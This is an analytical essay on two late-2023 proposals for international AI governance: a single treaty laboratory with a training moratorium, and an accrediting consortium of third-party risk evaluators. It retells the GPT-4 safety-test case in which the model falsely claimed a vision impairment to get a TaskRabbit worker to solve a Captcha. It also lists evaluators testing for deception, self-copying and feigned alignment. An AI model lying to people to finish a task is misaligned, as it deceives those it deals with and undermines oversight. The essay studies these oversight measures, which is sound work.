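# The late-2023 proposals for an international AI consortium: one exclusive laboratory, or a shared body of risk evaluators

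## The debate over international AI bodies in autumn 2023

In October 2023 two groups of researchers each published a plan for an international consortium to deal with the dangers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One group wanted a single laboratory, under an international treaty, with the sole right to build the most advanced systems anywhere in the world. The other wanted a body that would coordinate, accredit and set standards for the organisations that test AI systems for large-scale risks, without building any systems itself. Both plans came out shortly before the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

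### How companies built frontier AI in 2023

A frontier model such as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, gets its abilities from a training run, a very long computation in which the model predicts text or other data. After each batch, the computer adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. No one programs these abilities by hand or can identify them afterwards by inspecting the numbers.

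Developers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. A single addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second completes 10^21 in a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), and a thousand such chips complete 10^24 in the same time. Advocates of the single laboratory proposed legal limits at these two totals. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second, regardless of how long the machine runs.

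The growth of compute, the computing power behind AI models, was the main development in the field in 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the investor Ian Hogarth (2023) wrote that this compute had increased a hundred million times in ten years. More compute and more data produced more capable models, often in jumps. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. He expected models trained in 2024 to use up to a hundred times the compute of the largest models in 2023.

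Few organisations could afford to train a state-of-the-art AI model. The work needs thousands of AI accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, and almost all the developers used the data centres of large cloud companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the proposal for a single laboratory, described a handful of US-based companies as leading the field. It cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors in the world, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train such a model. The companies' stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. International control looked feasible because there were few companies and they depended on one kind of chip. The United States, Japan and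 the Netherlands were already using export controls to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China.

### Risk evaluations and responsible scaling policies

If a developer cannot predict what a model will be able to do, the obvious step is to test it. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the proposal for a body of testers, uses "evaluation" for any empirical assessment of a model's performance, capabilities or risks. The older kind of test in AI research is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that yields a score. In a risk evaluation, the tester looks for a particular ability or tendency that could do harm, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers, copying itself to other machines or helping somebody make a biological weapon.

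Hogarth retells an example from the safety tests on GPT-4. Researchers had the model try to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. One such exchange is enough to show that a model can lie in pursuit of a task, but a hundred exchanges without a lie would be much weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may have failed to find the right situation. Much of the later dispute about evaluations concerns this asymmetry.

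The developers did much of this testing themselves. There were few third-party evaluators, organisations that test systems they did not build. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six as of September 2023, without claiming the list was complete. The best connected was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose partners included both OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer.

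That September, Anthropic and the Center's testing team, ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Under such a policy, a company writes down in advance which capabilities it is prepared to handle safely, and at what point the risk would be too great to keep deploying a system or to train a larger one. It uses evaluations to detect when that point is near. Anthropic's version, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, sorts models into AI Safety Levels according to how far they could contribute to a catastrophe (thousands of deaths, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars). The levels are loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Models in 2023 were at level 2. Anthropic would test models at each level for warning signs of the next, and it promised to define those signs before training any model at the lower level. It had not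 yet defined the warning signs for level 4. Anthropic wrote the policy voluntarily, and no outside authority could enforce it.

### Hogarth's essay and the approach of the summit

Hogarth, who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, published his essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He argued that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect everyone alive, without democratic oversight and without knowing how to proceed safely. He called their goal "God-like AI", a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it, and he thought it might escape human control or destroy the human race. Staffing figures he had gathered for 2021 supported part of this criticism. Fewer than a hundred people at the main laboratories were working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's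 goals match human values. They made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

He borrowed his remedy from biology, where governments regulate research that makes viruses more dangerous far more strictly than new drugs. He wanted the same split between God-like AI and narrowly useful AI. As a thought experiment he imagined "The Island", a sealed and heavily guarded facility where experts would do all the work on God-like AI. Any other attempt to build it would be a crime, and a system could leave only once its makers had proved it safe. His precedent was Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Cern took the profit motive out of one kind of expensive research, but it is not a precedent for the ban, because no government ever outlawed rival colliders.

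Many people in the field thought this kind of talk was misguided. The essay followed an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Hogarth had signed along with more than 1,800 others. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, mocked the letter. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, called the idea of existentially dangerous AI "hype" that helped companies attract money, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

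AI companies, their critics and political leaders still called for an international body. The AI critics Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel asked for an international agency in *The Economist* in April, and Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published their own call in May. Hausenloy and colleagues also list the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak among the supporters of such a body. By the autumn, Hogarth chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, which intended to take an active part in testing frontier models.

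The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* announced a meeting of governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers to discuss the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and internationally coordinated action against them. In September the government set five objectives. UKTN's *Government lays out AI Safety Summit objectives* (2023) reported the first three as a shared understanding of the risks, a "forward process" for international collaboration, and measures that organisations should take. techUK's *AI Safety Summit* listed the other two as finding areas for joint safety research and showing how safe development could let AI do good around the world. The objectives neither proposed a new institution nor ruled one out, and the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) stressed that the meeting should complement existing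 international efforts and avoid duplicating them.

Campaigners hoped for more from the Bletchley summit. In *Taking control*, a revised version of a policy report aimed at the summit, Andrea Miotti (2025) graded the possible outcomes in advance. He classed voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves as insufficient, including responsible scaling policies, a variant of which was on the summit's list of discussion topics. An excellent outcome required world leaders to agree on concrete limits to the growth of AI systems. The declaration that countries agreed at Bletchley left such limits for later.

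### The institutions already under discussion

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, gave anyone designing an international AI body that autumn a starting point. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper listed eight jobs that might need doing internationally, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance, and grouped them into four model institutions. Three of these are relevant to what followed, while the fourth, a scientific panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has little bearing on it.

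The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops cutting-edge AI systems and distributes them. Its main purpose would be to widen access, since most societies cannot afford to train such systems and private firms may not design or price them for poorer countries. More speculatively, states might accept stricter rules on AI in exchange for membership, and a neutral coalition with strong technology might calm a race between great powers. Ho and colleagues cite Hogarth's essay among the sources of this model. They also point to the Atomic Development Authority, which planners proposed after the Second World War to hold dangerous nuclear technology in common. To succeed, the Collaborative would have to spread a technology that may be dangerous in the wrong hands.

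An AI Safety Project would resemble Cern or the fusion experiment ITER. It would bring leading researchers together, give them a great deal of compute, and negotiate access to the companies' best models, so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues doubted whether companies would hand over models their business depends on, and worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the risky systems.

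The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do. Checks could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. However, international standard-setting is slow, and states need a reason to join. One suggestion was that states could refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified, just as countries close their airspace to flights from places without the proper certification.

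Ho and colleagues were lukewarm about all four models in their closing assessments. None of the four included a worldwide ban on building frontier AI, which is the most important point for the later argument. The Collaborative would work alongside private developers and might buy from them, and the Safety Project would depend on their goodwill. The proposal closest to a ban is control over "inputs" such as chips, data and models, which Ho and colleagues suggest exploring in the longer term if falling costs put harmful systems within many people's reach.

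### Two proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in a paper published on 13 October 2023. Jason Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore, Miotti at the AI company Conjecture and Claire Dennis at Princeton University. MAGIC would combine a laboratory like the Collaborative and a research programme like the Safety Project with a global moratorium on everyone else's advanced training runs, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP. The proposal resembles Hogarth's Island but adds a treaty. The paper explicitly leaves aside the plan's political feasibility.

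Fifteen authors, led by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, proposed the evaluators' consortium the same month. They place it closest to Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization, with some of the scientific panel's work added. It would stand between developers, testers and governments, certify the testers, and coordinate a joint response, such as a pause by several companies, when a test finds something dangerous. Developers would continue to build their own systems. One author worked at Apollo Research, one of the six evaluators the paper lists, so the proposal came partly from the field the consortium would regulate.

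Both proposals start from the premise that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that testing a finished system comes too late, because the system may improve rapidly while it is still in training. They point out that governments can control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to engineer one first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that testing must be continuous, and under their plan testers would probe the largest models both during and after training. The objection to late testing therefore only partly applies to their plan. The two groups mainly disagree about whether companies should be allowed to start training such a model when neither the company nor its testers can predict what it will be able to do.

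## The case for one international laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues would not let a company start such a training run at all. They start from the unpredictability of AI models and conclude that one international laboratory should have a world monopoly on building the most advanced ones. A reader can accept the early steps of this argument and still reject the last, so it helps to go through them in order.

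### From unpredictable models to a monopoly

To support its claim that advanced AI is unpredictable, the paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called large AI models "black boxes" before a US Senate committee in July 2023. It also quotes the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. The paper concludes that an advanced model's capabilities are "unbounded", meaning that no one can be sure where they end.

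The two quotations are decent evidence that testers miss things. The paper also assumes that a model can turn dangerous halfway through its training, but the quotations don't support this, and the paper reports no experiment on it. The remark about a million users also raises a problem for the paper's own remedy. A sealed laboratory that releases nothing would not have those users, so its staff would have to find the hidden abilities without their help.

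If that premise holds, controls have to start before there is a finished system to audit. In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an essay for *Time* ahead of the summit, Miotti defended such early controls by comparing them to the strict rules on research into dangerous pathogens, as Hogarth had also done. The comparison fails in one respect, because a government can sort pathogen research by what the scientist intends to make, while an AI developer sets out to make a generally useful model and finds out afterwards what else it can do. A rule about intentions would therefore cover no one, but a rule about the size of the training run would at least cover the large models.

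Control before development means constant oversight of the training itself, with the means to abort a run that shows signs of danger. The plan still includes testing, but the tests happen during the run, and whoever finds signs of danger has the authority to stop it. An inspector with that authority could in principle work in a company's data centre, so the argument so far does not require a monopoly.

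The case for a single laboratory rests on competitive pressure. The MAGIC paper predicts that safer systems will be slower to develop and less capable, so a company that builds them will lose business to one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to counter this pressure at every company and on every training run, whereas a single laboratory would have no competitors. That holds only if governments ban advanced training everywhere else, so the proposal pairs the laboratory with a moratorium. Without the ban, MAGIC would be another competing developer, though with better security.

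A supporter of a limit on compute can reasonably oppose exempting MAGIC from the ban. If the reason for the ban is that nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, then MAGIC's scientists don't know either. The best answer is that under a ban with no exemption, nobody would learn how to make AI safe, and the world would give up the medicines and wealth that safe AI might bring. The MAGIC proposal describes its aim as "careful stewardship" and rejects absolute prohibition. The argument for an exemption holds only if the laboratory really would work differently from the companies it replaces.

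### Exclusive rights and safer designs

The authors describe MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and they concede a weakness under each heading.

Exclusivity means the sole right to do advanced AI research beyond a certain level of capability. The MAGIC proposal does not define that level and instead relies on the compute used in a training run, which officials can measure. Only MAGIC could train models above the moratorium threshold. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs, and would later also control the supply of specialised chips. Countries would oversee the largest runs below the threshold through reporting requirements and regular audits.

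CERN and ITER serve as models for MAGIC because both control technology that exists nowhere else. The authors note that ITER is too expensive and complicated for any single country to replicate. But Heim estimates that about thirty organisations could probably gather the chips for frontier AI, so MAGIC would be exclusive only as long as governments enforced its exclusivity by law.

Most AI work would continue outside MAGIC. Companies could still build narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, and academics could still work on safety problems that don't require giant models, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do. In one version of the plan, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a pool of machines that outside researchers would use remotely while MAGIC's staff monitored their use. The authors admit that smaller models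 carry some risk of misuse, but think human oversight can largely control them.

An acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that compute may not remain a good measure of how advanced a model is, because developers will get the same abilities from less of it as methods improve. The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold over time, so the ban would cover smaller training runs.

Once it had its monopoly, MAGIC would start with models at the level of the largest existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, rather than build something bigger. Its scientists would look for designs that people can interpret and that have known limits. Their first target would be a system that matches existing models and is provably safe. If they succeeded, they could slowly extend its abilities. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The proposal calls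 this differential technological development, which means advancing safer technologies while holding back dangerous ones.

No company in 2023 was working under a rule like that. It is the most attractive part of the plan, but also the least developed. The authors do not say what would count as a proof. They admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, and argue only that such designs seem possible in theory. One candidate, "Cognitive Emulations", would imitate human-like processes so that its limits are predictable. Another, the "Open Agency" approach, would separate the parts of a system that model the world, plan and act. The authors add that human beings are human-level systems, and that no one person has so far wiped out humanity. This is a fair argument that safe minds of this level can exist, although no human being has ever been proved safe, and it does not help an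 engineer build one.

A black-box model with more compute would outperform all these designs. The MAGIC proposal borrows the term "safety tax" for the speed, capability or revenue a developer gives up for safety. Connecting a system to the internet, for example, makes it more useful and easier to sell, but also harder to contain. The moratorium is meant to make such losses acceptable by removing competitors who don't accept them. It cannot make the research succeed, and MAGIC might spend years at its first stage without a proof. MAGIC's proposers could accept that outcome more easily than a government that had joined for the economic benefits.

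The MAGIC proposal also warns that the laboratory's successes could be dangerous. MAGIC might learn to get the abilities of a large black-box model out of a much smaller one that is easier to understand. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Outsiders could also do more with training runs small enough to be legal, which would weaken the moratorium. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

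### Secrecy, membership and shared benefits

Because of that risk, and the risk that someone steals a finished system, the paper proposes making MAGIC one of the most secure places on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet, and biometric locks, cameras and patrols would protect the site. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and continuing "lifestyle monitoring", and each group would see only its own part of the project. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The paper suggests a neutral, stable location such as Singapore, which has the technical expertise and a strong relationship with both the United States and China.

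The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as evidence that secrecy on this scale is possible. The US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The example is less reassuring than the proposal suggests, because although the public did not find out, Soviet spies inside the project, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow. MAGIC would face the same risk of espionage.

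The security rules would also make working at MAGIC more like working at a weapons laboratory than at Cern, the institution its advocates most often compare it with. In his *Time* essay, Miotti quoted Cern's founding task of collaborating on research "of a purely fundamental nature", for the public good, but MAGIC would share a breakthrough with the outside world only after proving it safe.

The authors concede that a single closed site could slow the science down, since a variety of research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which they accept would be harder to secure and control. They also say researchers needn't move to a single site because they can work remotely, which seems hard to reconcile with using computers that have no outside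 connection.

The last of the four characteristics, collective support, is meant to keep the project from looking like a club for powerful states. States such as the United States and China might champion MAGIC with an initial coalition, but they would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other country join. Members would share the benefits. The paper predicts that scientific results, such as a cure for cancer and longer lives, would come first, from narrow systems that extend the work of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Once MAGIC had checked a result for safety, it could give the information to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough. The paper predicts that these would automate a large share of paid work, and members would then have to agree on how to divide the profits.

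This timetable leaves a gap, because in its first years MAGIC would offer members the kind of discoveries that private firms could still make without it. Narrow systems would stay legal for everybody, and a company had already built AlphaFold without any treaty. The benefits that only MAGIC could provide depend on general-purpose systems, which would first have to be proven safe, and that may take a long time. Until then, a government that joined would mainly get a reduction in risk and a say in how the technology develops. That might well be enough for a small country with no AI industry of its own.

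The MAGIC proposal also concedes that inclusion conflicts with security, because every additional country with scientists in the laboratory is another way for secrets to get out. It would let as many countries as possible join the moratorium but admit few people to the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose its researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, nationality, so that many countries had a scientist there. Governments without one would have to trust the accounts of those that had one.

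### Emergency powers and regulation

Miotti returned to the plan later that month in *Taking control*, which he wrote with Akash Wasil, a colleague at the campaign group Control AI. (The 2025 revision names Miotti alone.) Alongside MAGIC, the paper proposes that governments adopt a global cap on training compute and a rule that companies must produce affirmative evidence of safety before building certain large systems. The burden of proof would fall on the company, which would have to show a regulator that the risk was acceptably low.

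Together the measures divide AI development into tiers. The vast majority of AI work falls below the danger threshold and would be unaffected. Between that and the moratorium threshold, a company could proceed with approval from MAGIC or a national regulator that MAGIC had certified. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC could develop AI. In the earlier paper, the member states enforce the ban and check on one another. Miotti and Wasil give much of this work to the laboratory, which would also set and adjust the moratorium threshold. The laboratory would therefore have a clear conflict of interest, because it would be limiting the size of its rivals' projects.

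MAGIC would also prepare for emergencies. Detection systems would alert officials to a possible danger, and alarms would quickly warn MAGIC and the governments concerned. A "kill switch" would then let regulators halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. The switch would be a legally backed arrangement with developers and cloud companies rather than a single button. Regulators would hold regular drills to time a shutdown and make sure they could reach the right people. In one suggested drill, they would pretend that ChatGPT users had found a prompt for carrying out dangerous cyberattacks, and OpenAI would take the service offline for a few minutes.

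This is the most practical idea in either document, and it doesn't depend on a monopoly, since the drills only make sense if companies are still training and selling models. A single government could set up the system on its own territory, and the authors want a leading country to do so before any treaty exists. A shutdown would work on a model that a company runs on its own or rented servers. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, copies could be running on machines anywhere, with no one to contact to shut them all down.

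Detection is the harder part. Elsewhere in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil criticise company policies for relying on tests of dangerous capabilities, because no one has a complete list of the dangers or reliable tests for them. MAGIC would face the same problem in its detection system and in judging whether one of its own systems was safe enough to develop further. Miotti and Wasil list inventing better tests among MAGIC's tasks and admit that experts do not yet know how to give affirmative evidence of safety. The laboratory would therefore have to devise the standard it had to meet. Companies are in the same position, but MAGIC would have no competitors giving it a reason to set the standard low.

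### Other treaty drafts and the later plans

The same year the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a draft by Tolga Bilge, dealt differently with the question of what the laboratory itself may build. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals, summarise its limits. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to build models above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit suggested for MAGIC, and would also do research on alignment. Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP nobody could build anything, and that included the joint laboratory. (Miotti and Wasil drew on Bilge's treaty when they wrote their own draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).)

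A fixed ceiling partly answers the objection that MAGIC's scientists know no more about safety than anyone else's. Outsiders could check a number of this kind more easily than a safety proof produced inside a secret laboratory. But as methods improve, a ceiling that was cautious one year may be too high a few years later. A 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, avoids numbers. It would reserve systems above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international joint laboratory and prohibit those at an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. That version would stay current longer, but someone would have to judge a system's level of risk before anyone had built it.

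*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, called for limits on compute, a "CERN for AI Safety" and a separate commission to monitor whether states comply, so the scientists in the joint laboratory would not also have to do the monitoring. It also called for countries to have access to safe AI models over the internet, so that fewer of them would feel the need to race to build their own.

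Miotti and Bilge later worked together on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan for ControlAI written with Dave Kasten and James Newport. In the first phase, countries pass laws and create institutions that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of secret projects or rivalry between states. In the third, scientists develop ways to measure intelligence and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design and under human control.

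MAGIC's scientists would have begun work on safer advanced systems as soon as the ban was in place. *A Narrow Path* leaves the long-term science of building transformative AI to a later phase, after the ban has held and become stable, but it keeps the idea of a joint institution. One reader on the forum LessWrong saw the plan as a version of an AI Manhattan Project with long-term international stability and a ban on competitors. The reader suggested that industry might accept it more readily if its central body, called GUARD, could sell shares and subscriptions. That would bring back investors who wanted a return, when the main argument for a monopoly was that it would remove the commercial pressure to build quickly.

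### Political feasibility

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside political feasibility and the laws that a moratorium would need. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries with authority over most advanced AI development could first impose moratoriums at home, which could become the basis for a treaty and then for MAGIC. They present the plan as one possible scenario and say that a scientific observatory or an auditing body could work alongside it.

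*Taking control* is more ambitious about timing. Miotti and Wasil imagined most of the major AI powers signing within a year of the Bletchley summit. As evidence of public support, they cited polling in which 78 per cent backed a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 82 per cent preferred to slow its development. The preference for slowing development helps the case for a moratorium. But a watchdog inspects other people's work, so the backing for one supports a body of evaluators at least as well as it supports a world monopoly.

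The later plan drew a similar complaint. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* tests the plan against China's political incentives and finds its logic clear-headed, but says it mostly leaves out enforcement and what governments want. Designers of international projects have since tried to be more specific. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an organisation that would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, while the member states kept their own means of shutting it down.

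One reason to work on such plans before any government is ready to adopt one is that some event might suddenly change political opinion, and governments would then turn to whatever designs already existed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* only tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable, but argues more confidently that someone should prepare good versions of it. It includes a draft treaty in plain English and warns that the details are almost certainly wrong.

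## The case for an international consortium of risk evaluators

No state would have to sign a treaty before the evaluators' consortium could start work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that, without wider support, it could begin with a few testing organisations and one cooperative developer. Their plan also relies on weaker scientific assumptions than MAGIC does, because nobody would have to prove an AI system safe. They assume only that several independent groups, using common methods to look for different dangers, will find more than a company's own staff would alone.

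### The testing field in September 2023

For each of the six third-party evaluators on their list, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded what it tested for and, where they knew, its partners.

| Evaluator | What it tested for | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | self-copying, deception, other dangers | Anthropic, OpenAI, the British Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Apollo Research | models that only pretend to share their developers' goals | unknown |
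| Palisade Research | cyber-attacks, self-copying, other dangers | unknown |
| RAND Corporation | biological and cyber risks | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Scale AI | factual accuracy, reasoning, responsibility | unknown |
| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | a model's awareness of its own situation, deception | unknown |

The consortium's designers credit only RAND, an American policy research institute, with a strong record of objective research, and believe the others have strong ties to AI companies. Their table offers little support for this, since it lists the partners of four of the six as unknown, but they may have had personal links in mind more than contracts. They acknowledge that people with the skills to test frontier models often know one another. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which they draw on heavily, mentions one such link. Paul Christiano, who founded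 the Alignment Research Center, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, the organisation that the center's testing team became, had both worked at OpenAI.

A former employee may be a stricter judge of a company than an outsider who has never seen a model in training. The larger worry is that outsiders had little access. OpenAI ran an access programme for researchers, but its admissions were opaque, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme. Testers with personal connections therefore had a large advantage, and they might avoid subjects the companies would dislike, such as the concentration of economic and political power.

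Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that developers should do most capability testing themselves, partly because unreleased systems contain novel components that outsiders would struggle to assess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this argument hollow. They reply that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine equally novel and secret technology, sometimes in sealed sites that states have hardened against attack. The inspectors' work shows that outsiders can handle sensitive technology, but states admit them under signed agreements, and in 2023 no agreement obliged an AI company to admit anyone.

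The testers were also unevenly spread across risks. As an example of bad allocation, the proposal describes a hypothetical in which half of all evaluators work on deception while none works on the concentration of power or on a model's ability to make long-term plans. Its own table is close to this, since three of the six testers list deception and none lists either of the other two subjects. Evaluators have a reason to cluster if funders and colleagues reward quick progress, which is easier on risks that are simple to test. Some overlap is useful in such a young science because a second team can check the first team's result, but someone has to arrange it.

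Evaluators also had no common forum. A tester who found a dangerous ability, or a flaw in a popular test, could tell the others only through friends, academic publications or the flood of preprints. Legislators had no impartial body to consult. Organisations did not have to define their terms or report their results in the same way. The proposal predicted that demand for testing would grow fast as more organisations became able to train very large models.

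### How competition for clients lowers standards

Adding evaluators would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a law requires a certificate from an accredited evaluator before a company may release a large model, and the company may pick its evaluator. One firm, Strict, tests for eight weeks and has refused one model in four. Another, Quick, tests for two weeks and has never refused any. Both certificates satisfy the law. A developer with a launch date to meet will hire Quick, and a more careful developer will feel pressure to do the same once its main competitor has. Strict then loses income and has to close or shorten its tests, and Quick can respond by shortening its own.

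Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and describe a slower decline that follows from it. Because Quick finds few problems, it sees little need to spend money on better tests, and so it becomes less able to find them. A long record of clean results also makes it harder for an employee to raise the alarm. To look rigorous, Quick may report faults too small to delay a launch. Countries can also race to the bottom. A government with loose rules attracts AI companies and keeps much of the profit, while any large disaster would also hurt people abroad. Without an agreed standard, it can point to the most lenient evaluator's rules and adopt those.

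This reasoning is sound, but the paper has little direct evidence of such a race in AI. It cites press reports that Facebook suppressed evidence of harm from its systems, and that Google forced out a researcher over an article on the dangers of large language models. Both cases concern pressure on a company's own staff. A closer precedent is the failure of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which Hadfield and Clark cite as a warning. These private firms judged the safety of investments for everyone else, while the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government formally oversaw them.

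### What the consortium would do

The consortium would also act as an intermediary for academics and civil society groups. A central body would reduce the number of channels needed. If six evaluators, five developers and ten governments each dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, they would need 140 separate channels. With a consortium in the middle, they would need 21.

The consortium would also set standards for the tests and for how evaluators report the results, and it would do so faster than a government could. The proposal suggests that reporting standards may be more urgent, because Anthropic had described difficulties in working with outside evaluators.

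The consortium would also advise regulators, helping them build their own ability to assess risks and certifying evaluators so that regulators know whose results to trust. Because the British Taskforce also planned to test frontier models, the proposal leaves open the possibility that the consortium might do only the parts of this work that the Taskforce and other new bodies left undone.

Proponents of a consortium of risk evaluators cite a 2023 survey in which governance experts rated fifty possible measures against the dangers of advanced AI. The experts ranked risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities highest. The survey supports testing in general, which a government could do without a consortium.

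### One system's path through the process

Under the proposal, a company that wanted to train a model with ten times the compute of any earlier one would have to apply to the consortium before it started. The consortium would then classify the planned system as "frontier" or "fringe", based mainly on the compute used in training. A fringe system is still advanced enough to need rigorous testing, but it is no larger than models that evaluators already know well. The proposal gives no threshold in FLOP, though it classes models on the scale of GPT-4 as frontier systems.

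This model is clearly a frontier system, so the consortium would assign it several accredited evaluators with different specialities, perhaps one in biological weapons, one in cyber-attacks and one in deception. They would test it repeatedly during training, both with known tests and by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In the terms of Anthropic's scaling policy, they would look for warning signs of the safety level above the model's intended one. Each evaluator would then submit a report recommending that the system be approved or rejected.

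Suppose one team finds, halfway through training, that its model can break into a well-defended computer network, which no earlier model could do. The consortium would quickly warn other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers warn one another about an unpatched software flaw. Several developers would then act together in response to the finding. The test that caught the danger, or an improved version of it, would become part of the standard for every later system.

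The best-known form of joint action is coordinated pausing, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise it, developers would agree in advance that if a test found a dangerous capability in one system, they would all pause work on that system and any others that might have the same capability. The pause could cover training, testing or release. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason to play down what it finds, but less of one if its competitors have promised to pause too.

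The joint response to dangerous evaluation results is the most valuable part of the plan, but much of it is still missing. According to the paper, hardly anyone had worked out how such a response would operate, what it should include besides a pause, or who should coordinate it. The paper proposes the consortium as coordinator but does not say who would decide that a pause could end. Warning other developers also carries a risk, because a developer who learns that a competitor's model can break into networks also learns that such a model is possible. The paper suggests sharing results through both private and public channels, but does not develop the idea.

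Fringe systems would be easier to evaluate. Evaluators would use tests already proven on systems of that size when they were at the frontier. The tests would be just as rigorous, but evaluators would not have to keep searching for unknown abilities during training. Commercial testing platforms could take on much of this work, and AI might one day automate some of it, if evaluators could trust the AI systems involved. When a new safety level arrived, every system on the scale of the old frontier would become fringe, and the scarce experts would move on to the newest models.

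The line between frontier and fringe therefore rises as companies build larger systems, while MAGIC's moratorium threshold would fall as methods improve. They move in opposite directions because MAGIC's limit is meant to keep dangerous systems from being built, while the consortium's line is used to decide where to send the best testers. But a rising line could miss a model of modest size that gained a new ability from a better training method. The consortium proposal allows for factors other than scale without naming them. It also leaves open how to classify a model made by further training a frontier model.

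The process starts with an application, so it works only for developers who apply. Under the proposal, finding the others is not the consortium's job. The proposal names open-source projects and rogue states as the likely gaps and suggests closing them with controls on compute, which it says need much more work.

### Keeping the evaluators independent

In the example of Strict and Quick, the problem arises because the client chooses its evaluator. Under the proposal, the consortium could instead assign evaluators to each frontier system according to their strengths, so Quick would gain nothing from its reputation for leniency. Using several evaluators would also reduce the damage from a poor one. The proposal describes diversity and redundancy as the best available protection while the science is so uncertain.

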